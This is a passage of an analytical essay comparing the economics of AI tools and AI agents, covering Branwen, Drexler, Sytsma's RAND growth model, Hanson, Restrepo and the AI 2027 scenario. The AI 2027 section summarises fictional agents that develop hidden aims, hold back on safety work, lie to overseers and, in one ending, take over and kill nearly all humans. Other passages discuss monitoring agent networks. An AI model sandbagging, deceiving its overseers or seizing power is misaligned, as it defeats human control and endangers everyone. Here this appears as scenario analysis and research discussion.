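Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents beat tools on economic grounds and on intelligence. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a person takes a share h of the time and the AI's share becomes s times faster, then

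speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If a person's work takes up half the time of a process, an AI that does the other half ten times faster speeds up the whole process 1.8 times, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double its speed. So the faster the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

Human contributions can also become harmful. In "advanced chess", each team combines people and chess programs. At first the humans chose most moves, but later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. Branwen writes that from about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

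This argument applies much more strongly to Karnofsky's tools than to Drexler's services, because Drexler doesn't require a person to approve every step. He thinks basic AI research could run fast with little human guidance, while people help decide what the applications should do and monitor them from outside the fast loop. Branwen concedes that regulation, or fear of rare but terrible failures, may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Sytsma compares a Tool World with an Agent World and estimates how much growth is at stake.

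Branwen's second argument is that the ability to choose also makes a system better at thinking. Suppose a program has to find, to within 0.001, the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where a dose stops being safe. If it learns from random examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. A program that can choose its examples needs only ten, because it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat.

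He finds the same advantage at every level of AI. Networks do better when they can focus on the important parts of an input, or spend longer on hard inputs. Training works better when a program selects the examples, and automated search can improve the design of a network. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that weren't in the records of human games.

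Drexler's model can account for most of these examples. Choosing data, training settings and designs is part of development, and separate services can do it. The hospital's X-ray program could come from thousands of automated experiments and still only read X-rays. A translation program can likewise concentrate on part of a sentence without having plans for the wider world. The examples show that choice improves AI, but not that one system has to make all the choices.

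Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. He notes that the agent must first learn when acting is useless, and he concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof is even weaker for a buyer, because it does not account for what the systems cost.

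### Alexander's and Shah's objections

In his 2019 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander wrote that much of the report now seemed like common sense to him, but he reached no firm conclusion. He pointed out that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers can build a separate machine for each, such as cars, cranes and guns. But he doubted that every task can be divided this well. Planning the defence against a nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from, and people handle such problems with common sense drawn from many areas of life. Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge, and even learn as it goes, and still only provide a service.

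Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to produce. If developers train AI to succeed in simulated worlds, somewhat as evolution produced humans, the AI might develop agent-like drives that they didn't intend. Drexler had argued that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals, though he acknowledged that this kind of training has its own risks. Who is right depends on the training methods, and neither could settle the question by argument in 2019.

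The most important disagreement is about incentives. If an AI service only gives advice, and people who follow it make paperclips 10 percent more effectively, an agent that could do better would be worth building. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler disagreed because he thought a system able to make any service already supplies whatever a self-improving agent could offer. Yet he also wrote that such agents seem likely to appear "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to build them. He acknowledged that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He hoped the agents would arrive late, in a world where advanced security services could contain them.

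Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, thought the services model more likely than any single alternative because it extends existing trends, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. He thought somebody might discover one learning method that works for almost everything. General agents could then arrive before specialised services had spread, and someone would build them because most of the economic gains would remain. Drexler, however, found it hard to imagine a single system that could generalise across all human knowledge.

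### What large language models changed

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Such models learn to predict text, and their successors could each translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code using a single set of parameters. This was close to the discovery Shah had described.

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many services. His argument that a general agent must be more complicated than a set of services had lost much, but not all, of its force. General agents also looked easier to achieve than he had thought.

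Drexler still considered his abstract model a good fit. Companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, which made them cheaper and more reliable. As he put it, "Generality facilitates specialization." He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones.

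Early language models didn't fully fit either Drexler's or Branwen's view. They were far more general than one would expect from Drexler's services model. But they acquired most of their ability from a fixed body of text, without choosing their data or acting in the world, which counts against Branwen's claim that acting is what makes systems intelligent. However, text written by people is full of people pursuing goals, and Branwen noted how well GPT-3, a 2020 model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

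By December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams. Karnofsky's default picture has failed, since developers built general systems that do more than display advice. Drexler's prediction is harder to judge. A team with a coordinator and several specialists resembles his services, but its members may all be copies of one general model with different instructions. The model's generality goes against his prediction, but most of its jobs are bounded tasks ordered by customers, as he expected.

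### General ability from networks of limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, take up a version of Drexler's idea that includes language models. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do any task that humans can routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" in a network of agents, none of which has this ability alone.

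Their example is a financial report that none of the agents involved could have produced alone. A coordinating agent assigns a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth to run the trend analysis in code. The coordinating agent then writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues base much of their argument on price. They call a lone frontier model "prohibitively expensive for the vast majority of tasks" and say businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough. The costly-general scenario starts from the same premise, but they conclude that general ability can become widespread even while every general model stays expensive, if cheap agents can divide up the work.

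They add that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. A slight advantage may not be enough, however, because each hand-off is another chance for error. If four agents work in sequence and each is right 95 percent of the time, the result is right 81 percent of the time. Suppose the team costs $1 a try, a general model is right 90 percent of the time, and checking either result costs $5. The team then costs $7.37 per correct result. The general model costs $16.67 per correct result at $10 a try, but at between $1 and $1.63 a try it costs less per correct result than the team, even though each try costs more.

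In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models failed at software tasks longer than three hours. A year later, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. General ability now seems less likely to appear in a network of agents before it appears in a single model. The case for combining cheap agents still holds because it depends on prices.

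Such networks grow faster when agents can easily find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared communication standards, which let agents from different makers exchange requests. Networks stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, general ability could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinating program. People could also join the network, doing physical or specialist tasks for agents that set the objectives.

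A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no such release, so general ability could emerge in one without anyone noticing. The authors suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Drexler had raised a similar concern, that interactions among services could produce agent-like behaviour, and left it for further study. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also notes that verifying each agent doesn't ensure that the whole system is safe. It adds that even a single general model would have to operate among many other agents, so the problem remains even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong.

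Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and the financial system, with people checking outputs before they affect the outside world. Their proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies agent markets by whether somebody designed them and by how easily transactions cross their borders. A market that nobody designed and that has no effective border is the ordinary economy with AI agents in it, and the paper treats this as the default. Isolating a market makes agents much less useful, because they can't pay a supplier or book a delivery without waiting for a person. Companies that accepted those limits would be slower than competitors that didn't, unless the same rules applied to both.

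## RAND's model of an economy with AI tools and one with AI agents

Drexler and Branwen disagreed about whether general agents are worth more than tools, but neither estimated the difference. Tobias Sytsma estimated it in an October 2025 RAND study that models the same advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. AI only helps people work in Tool World, while in Agent World it also works on its own, and firms get more agents by buying more computers. Sytsma treats the two scenarios as outer limits and expects the real economy to end up between them.

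### How the two economies produce goods

Output in Tool World is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α).

Y is GDP, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. The exponent α (alpha) is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1 − α).

N is the number of agents, and ω (omega) is the number of human workers that one agent equals. Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10. At the upper end, an agent works around the clock, which is about four times a person's hours, and gets roughly twice as much done per hour.

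The number of agents follows a simple rule:

N = χ × C.

C is the stock of computing hardware, and χ (chi) is a conversion factor, the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. The stock grows when the economy buys hardware and shrinks as hardware ages:

yearly change in C = (s × Y ÷ P) − (δ × C).

Here s is the share of GDP spent on new hardware, P is the price of a unit, and δ (delta) is the share of the stock that becomes worthless each year. Sytsma draws s from a range of 0.3 to 10 percent. He sets δ at 10 percent in the text but at 15 percent in his list of parameters. P falls by 15 percent a year.

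From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, the conversion factor also rises as hardware gets cheaper:

χ = (χ at the start) × (P in 2025 ÷ P now)^η.

Sytsma calls this self-replication, although the formula depends only on the price of hardware. The exponent η (eta) ranges from 0.1 to 1. By 2045 the price falls to 3.9 percent of its starting level, which raises χ to 1.4 times its starting value if η is 0.1 and 26 times if η is 1.

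### How they produce ideas

Technology improves through research:

yearly change in A = λ × R^β × A^φ.

R is research effort, measured in human researchers. λ (lambda) is a constant that Sytsma chose so that technology initially grows 0.9 percent a year. β (beta) is 1, so twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas, and starts at 0.45. In Agent World it can shift by up to 0.03 either way as agents take over research.

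Sytsma writes that a φ above zero makes ideas harder to find. In the printed equation, a positive φ means that existing knowledge helps researchers find new ideas, though the growth rate still falls over time because φ is below 1. The slip makes little difference when φ is 0.45. If technology doubles and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls to 68 percent of its former level under the printed equation and to 73 percent under Sytsma's description.

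The two worlds differ in who counts towards R:

- Tool World: R = (1 + ψ) × human researchers, with ψ (psi) between 0.1 and 0.9.
- Agent World: R = human researchers + (ψ × agent researchers), with ψ between 1 and 20.

So a tool can't quite double a researcher's output, while a single agent may equal 20 researchers.

### The results

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different random draw from the ranges.

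| Economy | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the economy with agents is 3.55 times as large in 2045 as the one with tools. In most runs, the two economies start to diverge in size within 10 to 15 years.

The 3.55 is a poor guide to a typical run. Twenty years of growth at the two mean rates gives a ratio of

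(1.058 ÷ 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1,

and the median rates give about 1.65. The average is higher because growth compounds, so a few runs with very fast growth end up with enormous economies. If nine runs finish at 1.65 and a tenth at 20.65, their average is 3.55. Sytsma reports that in some runs the agent economy becomes several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1.0 to the average of all 1,000 runs.

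In about 2 percent of runs, the tool economy grows faster, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when agents are few and not very productive. The result is partly an artefact of the equations, which give human researchers in Agent World no benefit from tools, though in reality they would keep them. Suppose the economy has 170 million workers, roughly the American labour force, and 0.5 percent of them (850,000) are researchers. Tools with a ψ of 0.5 then add the equivalent of 425,000 researchers, while 100,000 agents, each equal to one researcher, add at most 100,000.

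The model also leaves out most uses of AI tools. In Tool World, AI helps only researchers, so a program that halves the time a nurse spends on notes adds nothing to output. Sytsma cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations, but uses it only to set the range of productivity gains in research. If every worker gained that much, output would rise by 9 to 36 percent even with the same capital and technology. The model's estimate that tools add 3 percent to output by 2045 is therefore probably much too low, which makes the gap between the two worlds too wide.

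### The conversion factor is the cost of general AI

Sytsma tested which of the uncertain numbers best predicted the growth gap between the worlds. The conversion factor was the best predictor, and the share of GDP spent on hardware and the agents' research productivity also mattered a good deal.

An agent needs 1 ÷ χ units of hardware, so the hardware for one agent costs P ÷ χ. The conversion factor is thus the cost of general AI turned upside down. Sytsma's range for it runs from 0.00001 to 0.01. With 10 billion units of hardware and 170 million human workers, each as productive as an agent, that gives:

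| Conversion factor | Hardware per agent | Agents | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 units | 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 100 units | 100 million | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the production formula. In the second row, for example, the workforce grows by a factor of 270 ÷ 170 = 1.59, and 1.59^0.65 is about 1.35. General AI exists in both rows, but in the first it is so expensive that its effect on GDP would be lost to rounding in the statistics. Sytsma's Agent World therefore includes the costly-general scenario as one end of a range.

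The real conversion factor depends on the unit of hardware. Sytsma uses the petaflop-day, the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day. Because this unit measures work rather than a stock of machines, his range makes sense only if it refers to the work available in a year. He assumes that an agent needs as many operations as a human brain, which he also puts at 10¹⁵ a second, for 5.7 hours a day. That comes to 0.24 petaflop-days a day, or 87 a year, close to the smallest requirement in his range, 100 units. The largest is about 1,000 times as much. No run starts with an agent that needs much less computing than a brain.

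In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the number of digital workers without relying on a comparison with the brain. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's computers generated in a day and divided that by the number of tokens needed to do a person's daily work. This gave about 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Those computers performed around 10²⁵ operations a day, or 42 million petaflop-days a year, so the implied conversion factor is about 0.17, which is 17 times the top of Sytsma's range. Even the low end of the interval gives 0.0095, just below the top of that range.

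Epoch AI assumed that chips deliver only 5 to 30 percent of their rated capacity when they run models. The factor falls to between 0.008 and 0.05 when measured against rated capacity. More importantly, the estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, whereas Sytsma's agents can do any job. An agent that could do the remaining tasks might need far more computing, which would lower the factor further.

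Later estimates make the expensive end of the range look less likely. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, a gain of 77 percent in agent work per unit of hardware. Sytsma's model allows the conversion factor to rise by at most 18 percent a year.

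Sytsma's hardware stock also grows slowly by recent standards. In each run, hardware takes a constant share of GDP, so purchases usually grow by 20 to 25 percent a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Such growth can't last long at the present level of spending. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 1 percent of world GDP. That share is three times the bottom of Sytsma's range and a tenth of the top.

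### When machine labour is worth buying

In Sytsma's model, the economy spends the same share of GDP on hardware however much an AI agent costs, and nobody compares that cost with a worker's wage. Other economists have made this comparison central to their models.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson assumes that intelligent machines are possible but at first "prohibitively expensive", so nobody makes any. Meanwhile, ordinary computers make workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, an intelligent machine eventually costs no more than the worker it could replace. Investors then build as many as the demand for labour requires, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

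The cost in this comparison is what a machine must earn in a year to repay its buyer:

required earnings = price × (interest rate + yearly fall in price).

A $100,000 machine must earn $5,000 a year to be worth buying if interest is 5 percent and its price is steady. If its price falls by 30 percent a year, the machine must earn $35,000, because the buyer could have waited and paid less. Rapid progress in hardware therefore makes people put off buying it.

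Hanson's rule can be applied to Sytsma's agents by adding the hardware's yearly ageing. Suppose a unit of hardware costs $1,000 in 2025 and a worker earns $60,000. With 8 percent interest, a 15 percent price fall and 15 percent ageing, the hardware has to earn 38 percent of its price each year.

| Conversion factor in 2025 | Hardware for one agent | Required earnings in 2025 | Required earnings in 2045 |
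|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $100,000 | $38,000 | $57 to $1,060 |
| 0.00001 | $100 million | $38 million | $57,000 to $1.06 million |

The 2045 figures depend on how strongly the conversion factor responds to cheaper hardware. At one end of the range, agents are worth hiring immediately, while at the other they become worth hiring in 2045 at the earliest, and firms that followed Hanson's rule would not hire them for the entire period. The $1,000 is arbitrary because Sytsma gives no dollar price, but a thousandfold range in the conversion factor produces a thousandfold range in cost at any price.

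When agents are cheap, Hanson's rule leads to much faster growth than Sytsma's fixed share. In Hanson's main example, the price of computers halves every two years, and growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once machines replace labour. With Sytsma's slower price fall of 15 percent a year, Hanson's formula still gives about 23 percent. Growth is this fast because investors keep building machines as long as doing so is profitable. Growth would be slower if some work still required people. If a fifth of labour's original share of output stayed with people, the economy in the main example would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

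Hanson also considers an economy with many kinds of jobs, in which computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. The transition can still be quick. If the human advantage is three times as large in a job near the top of the scale as in one near the bottom, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Hanson again assumes that computer prices halve every two years, and also that output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Under those conditions, a world of cheap narrow AI and costly general AI might not last long.

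In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that each kind of work takes a particular amount of computing to automate. He defines general AI as the knowledge of how to do all of it with a finite amount of computing, which makes automation possible but not necessarily worthwhile. For example, if an hour of a therapist's work takes 2,000 units of computing at $0.05 each, the machine costs $100 an hour, and a therapist who charges $40 keeps the job. If the price falls to $0.01 per unit, the machine costs $20 an hour, and the therapist can't charge more than $20 for the same work.

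Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. He shows that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, because using general AI would cost more than their wages even if computing grew without limit.

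His model also separates two reasons automation is delayed. If algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone discovers how, and wages can drop suddenly. If computing is the constraint, firms know how to automate a task but wait until they can afford it. The costly-general scenario is the second case, so wages change gradually because hardware accumulates gradually.

In the long run, Restrepo's economy grows as fast as its computing capacity, or faster by a fixed multiple if machines also do research. It never reaches the runaway growth of Sytsma's most extreme runs, largely because Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. In Sytsma's model, higher output funds more hardware to run more agents, which raise output again.

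In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) criticise him for taking it as given. They argue that general AI could be feasible yet uneconomic for a long time, because many tasks cost orders of magnitude more when done by machines than by people, and hardware is improving more slowly than it used to. The yearly gain in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They also cite an analysis which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

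If a task is still cheaper to do by hand after 20 such halvings, automating it must have been about a million times too expensive at the start. That is believable for a vision system built for one small workplace, but much less so for a general model whose cost many firms share. The finding is therefore better evidence that narrow AI can be expensive than that general AI will be expensive.

### Perfect substitutes and a smooth transition

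Sytsma's formula adds agents and people together, so agents could do all the work if there were enough of them. He acknowledges that this may overstate growth, and that studies of current AI mostly find it complements human labour. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. If a fifth of all work needed a person, and the economy needed every kind of work in fixed proportions, people could all move into that fifth, and total labour could grow at most fivefold. With the same capital and technology, output could then rise by a factor of 2.8 at most, no matter how many agents there were.

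In the runs with the fastest growth, agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. The study gives different figures for how much faster these economies grow than Tool World by 2045: more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points in different passages. Economies in which agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a small part of the benefit.

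The threshold is partly due to arithmetic. If agents and people are equally good researchers, an agent share of 50 percent means one agent per person, 90 percent means nine, and 99 percent means 99. Going from 10 to 50 percent less than doubles total research effort, while going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by five. The high-share runs are also those that happened to draw cheap agents or heavy spending on hardware. They show what happens when general AI is cheap, but are weak evidence of what would happen if a government allowed agents into some laboratories and kept them out of others.

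Sytsma attributes the late acceleration to agents overcoming the growing difficulty of research. But in the high-share runs, technology grows only 1.4 times as fast in 2045 as at the start. If it started at the 0.9 percent he set in the model, it ends at about 1.3 percent, which is too slow to explain a 30-point advantage. Most of that advantage would have to come from agents doing ordinary work. The 1.3 percent rate is also inconsistent with his report that technology roughly quadruples in these runs, which would take more than a century at that rate.

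Tool World also has an unrealistic limit, because its AI can't do research without a person. Drexler's AI services could automate most of research without any general agent, and the laboratory robot in Liverpool has already run hundreds of experiments by itself. An economy of such autonomous narrow systems doesn't fit either of Sytsma's worlds. If tools made researchers ten times as productive, Tool World would start with ten times the flow of new ideas, but Sytsma allows at most 1.9 times.

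The model also leaves out unemployment, retraining, political resistance and limits on electricity. Some runs have thousands of agents for every person. If each of 170 million workers had 1,000 agents, and each agent used 100 watts, the agents would use 17,000 gigawatts in total. That is about 50 times the 327 gigawatts that one forecast cited by Sytsma gives for AI data centres in 2030.

A delay in AI's economic effects would by itself shrink the gap considerably. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma suggests that AI may take time to affect the economy, as electricity and the internet did. If Agent World grew at 2.0 percent a year for ten years and at 5.8 percent for the next ten, it would end up 1.44 times as large as Tool World instead of 2.1 times.

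### The economic cost of forgoing agents

Sytsma also asks how large the benefits of staying with tools, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for the lost growth. He imagines a planner who chooses between the two worlds without knowing which of the 1,000 runs will come true. The planner values output c at

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

or at the logarithm of c when γ is 1. A higher γ (gamma) means more aversion to risk, so bad runs count for more. Sytsma then calculates how much larger Tool World's output would have to be for the planner to find both worlds equally good.

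| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase needed | 23% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| In multiples of 2025 GDP | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

These increases are small for an economy that ends up 3.55 times as large, because the gains come late and Sytsma's discount rate of 8 percent makes a dollar in 2045 worth 21 cents today. Cautious planners also give little weight to the few runs with very large gains. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the cost of forgoing agents would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

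No run contains a catastrophe, since Sytsma assumes that agents are safe. His figures can still show how much danger would cancel the benefit. Take a planner with a γ of 2, and let p be the chance that agents destroy 90 percent of the output of the whole period. At this level of risk aversion, losing nine tenths makes output count ten times as heavily against the choice, so the two worlds are equally good when

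(1 − p) + 10p = 1.18.

The solution is p = 2 percent. If the disaster would destroy only half of output, the planner would accept a risk of up to 18 percent. Sytsma calls the threshold for choosing tools relatively modest. He also notes that preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more than any of these sums.

He also estimates the value of bringing takeoff forward by one year. The median estimate is 60 percent of GDP, or about $1.4 trillion a month for the United States, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 20 and 380 percent. He calculates this by adding up the discounted growth in output for every year from just before takeoff. This assumes that an earlier takeoff would move the whole economy one year ahead.

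That method counts growth that would have happened anyway as a gain from agents. For an economy with no agents and steady 2 percent growth, the same formula gives about 20 percent of GDP, the low end of Sytsma's range. Without this ordinary growth, a year's head start is worth closer to 40 percent of GDP.

Sytsma infers that for the most cautious planner, safety measures stop being worthwhile once they delay agents by about two years, because 5 percent of GDP per month adds up over 24 months to the 1.2 times GDP in the last column of the table. With the lower monthly figure, the limit would be three years. But the comparison combines the gain in a median run with the preferences of a planner who cares mostly about the worst runs, where agents add very little. For that planner, a delay of two or three years can't be as bad as going without agents until 2045.

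## AI 2027, a scenario of autonomous agents

In Sytsma's model, agents start to multiply in a year drawn at random. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead describes month by month how a company could get to that point. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who reviewed Drexler's report. They and three co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 simulation exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

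The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese competitor. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, because each improvement helps it make the next one sooner.

### From automated coding to automated research

AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, which means better methods as opposed to more computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it.

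| Date | Model | Copies at work | Thinking speed (human = 1) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Thousands | Not stated | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 250,000 | Not stated | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 | 50 |

Agent-1 writes good code but needs close management. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but only about as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing what to study. Agent-3 can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. By June 2027 most of the human staff can't contribute anything useful, and by September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. In December OpenBrain has superintelligence,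 which AI 2027 defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

About half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. The overall speed-up is therefore roughly

(multiplier + 1) ÷ 2.

A multiplier of 10 makes AI progress about 5.5 times as fast, and a multiplier of 50 about 25 times.

The number of copies accounts for little of the acceleration. From March to September, copies times speed rises from 6 million to 15 million, a factor of 2.5, while the multiplier rises 12.5-fold. Most of the gain has to come from better judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, which AI 2027 calls research taste.

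The date of the superhuman coder depends on a trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR. The study measured software tasks by how long they take people, and found that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that from 2024 the doubling took only four months. If an agent could handle one-hour tasks in March 2025, doubling every seven months would bring it to 11-hour tasks by March 2027, and doubling every four months would bring it to 64-hour tasks. But the scenario requires agents that succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person years. Reaching even one working year of 2,000 hours by March 2027 would take 11 doublings, or one every 2.2 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues arrive at the March 2027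 date by assuming that the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so the date depends on that assumption.

### The two endings

Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at tasks, and it rewards honesty only where a checker can tell true statements from those that merely look true. Agent-4 develops aims of its own, roughly to keep doing research and to gain knowledge and influence, and plans to build a successor that shares them. Researchers become suspicious when copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety work after random noise is added to them, as if they had been holding back. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

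In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials by giving excellent advice, and by mid-2028 they approve almost everything it recommends. America and China both let AI run new robot industries and weapons programmes. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor, a singleton in Takahashi's sense, secretly serves the aims of the systems that designed it. In 2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

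In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is instead 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to think in plain English so that people can read its reasoning. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President closes the projects of five American rivals and has most of their computers sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain's later models are superhuman and obedient.

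In this ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials keeps control of the superintelligence. Davidson considers this kind of concentration of power more likely than everyone losing control. The slowdown delays superintelligence until April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. AI 2027 stresses that it doesn't recommend either course.

### Why Agent-3 is scarce

AI 2027 assumes that the best systems become more expensive over time, while the price of any given level of ability falls about 50-fold a year, or tenfold every seven months. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and a version that costs a tenth as much late in the year. It completes Agent-3 in March 2027 but never sells it. Four months later, in July, it releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled model that is less capable and costs a tenth as much, but is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.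 Agent-5 is expensive and restricted to powerful officials in December 2027, but is open to the public by mid-2028.

Agent-3 itself would not be expensive to run. AI 2027 gives no price, but its other figures allow an estimate. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026, and in 2027 it uses 6 percent of its computing power to run Agent-3. On the 2026 budget, that would be $2.4 billion a year. Agent-3 does the work of 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed, so a year of a top coder's work would cost about $1,600. If the computing budget were five times as large in 2027, it would cost about $8,000.

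*AI 2027* is not a costly-general scenario, even during the few months when the public has no access to Agent-3. OpenBrain withholds the model, as some developers did with their strongest models in 2026. It cites the danger, but it also wants to use its computers for research. Selling Agent-3 would be expensive because it would have to give up research to do so. OpenBrain designs Agent-3-mini to run efficiently so that customers don't take computing power away from research.

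### Investors, rivals and revenue

*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that no company could act as freely as OpenBrain. OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, less than it spends on computing, so it keeps needing outside money. Real AI companies also depend on investors such as SoftBank, on the cloud providers that supply their computers, and on the chipmaker TSMC. These investors and suppliers could all demand a say in what the companies develop and sell.

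The essay also doubts the revenue forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on an estimate by the firm FutureSearch that OpenAI could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027, partly by selling software-engineering agents at $10,000 a month. With rivals less than a year behind, competition would probably force that price down. Earning $100 billion a year would take about 830,000 agents at $120,000 a year each, but 8.3 million at $12,000. Unless demand grew as fast as the price fell, cheaper general AI would bring in less revenue, leaving less computing power for research and delaying better general AI.

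This is a good reason to expect slower progress than in the story, and the estimate of $8,000 for a year of top-level coding shows how far competition could push prices down. The argument about investors is weaker. They could make OpenBrain serve more customers, leaving it fewer computers for research, but they have little reason to want a halt. Competition also makes stopping hard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledging that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The essay concedes that economic limits would matter less and less once superintelligence existed.

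### Experiments as a bottleneck

The LessWrong essay quotes a review of the scenario by Jack Wiseman, who argues that research output depends most on the computing power available for experiments, so a million extra programmers would help little if they all had to wait for the same computers.

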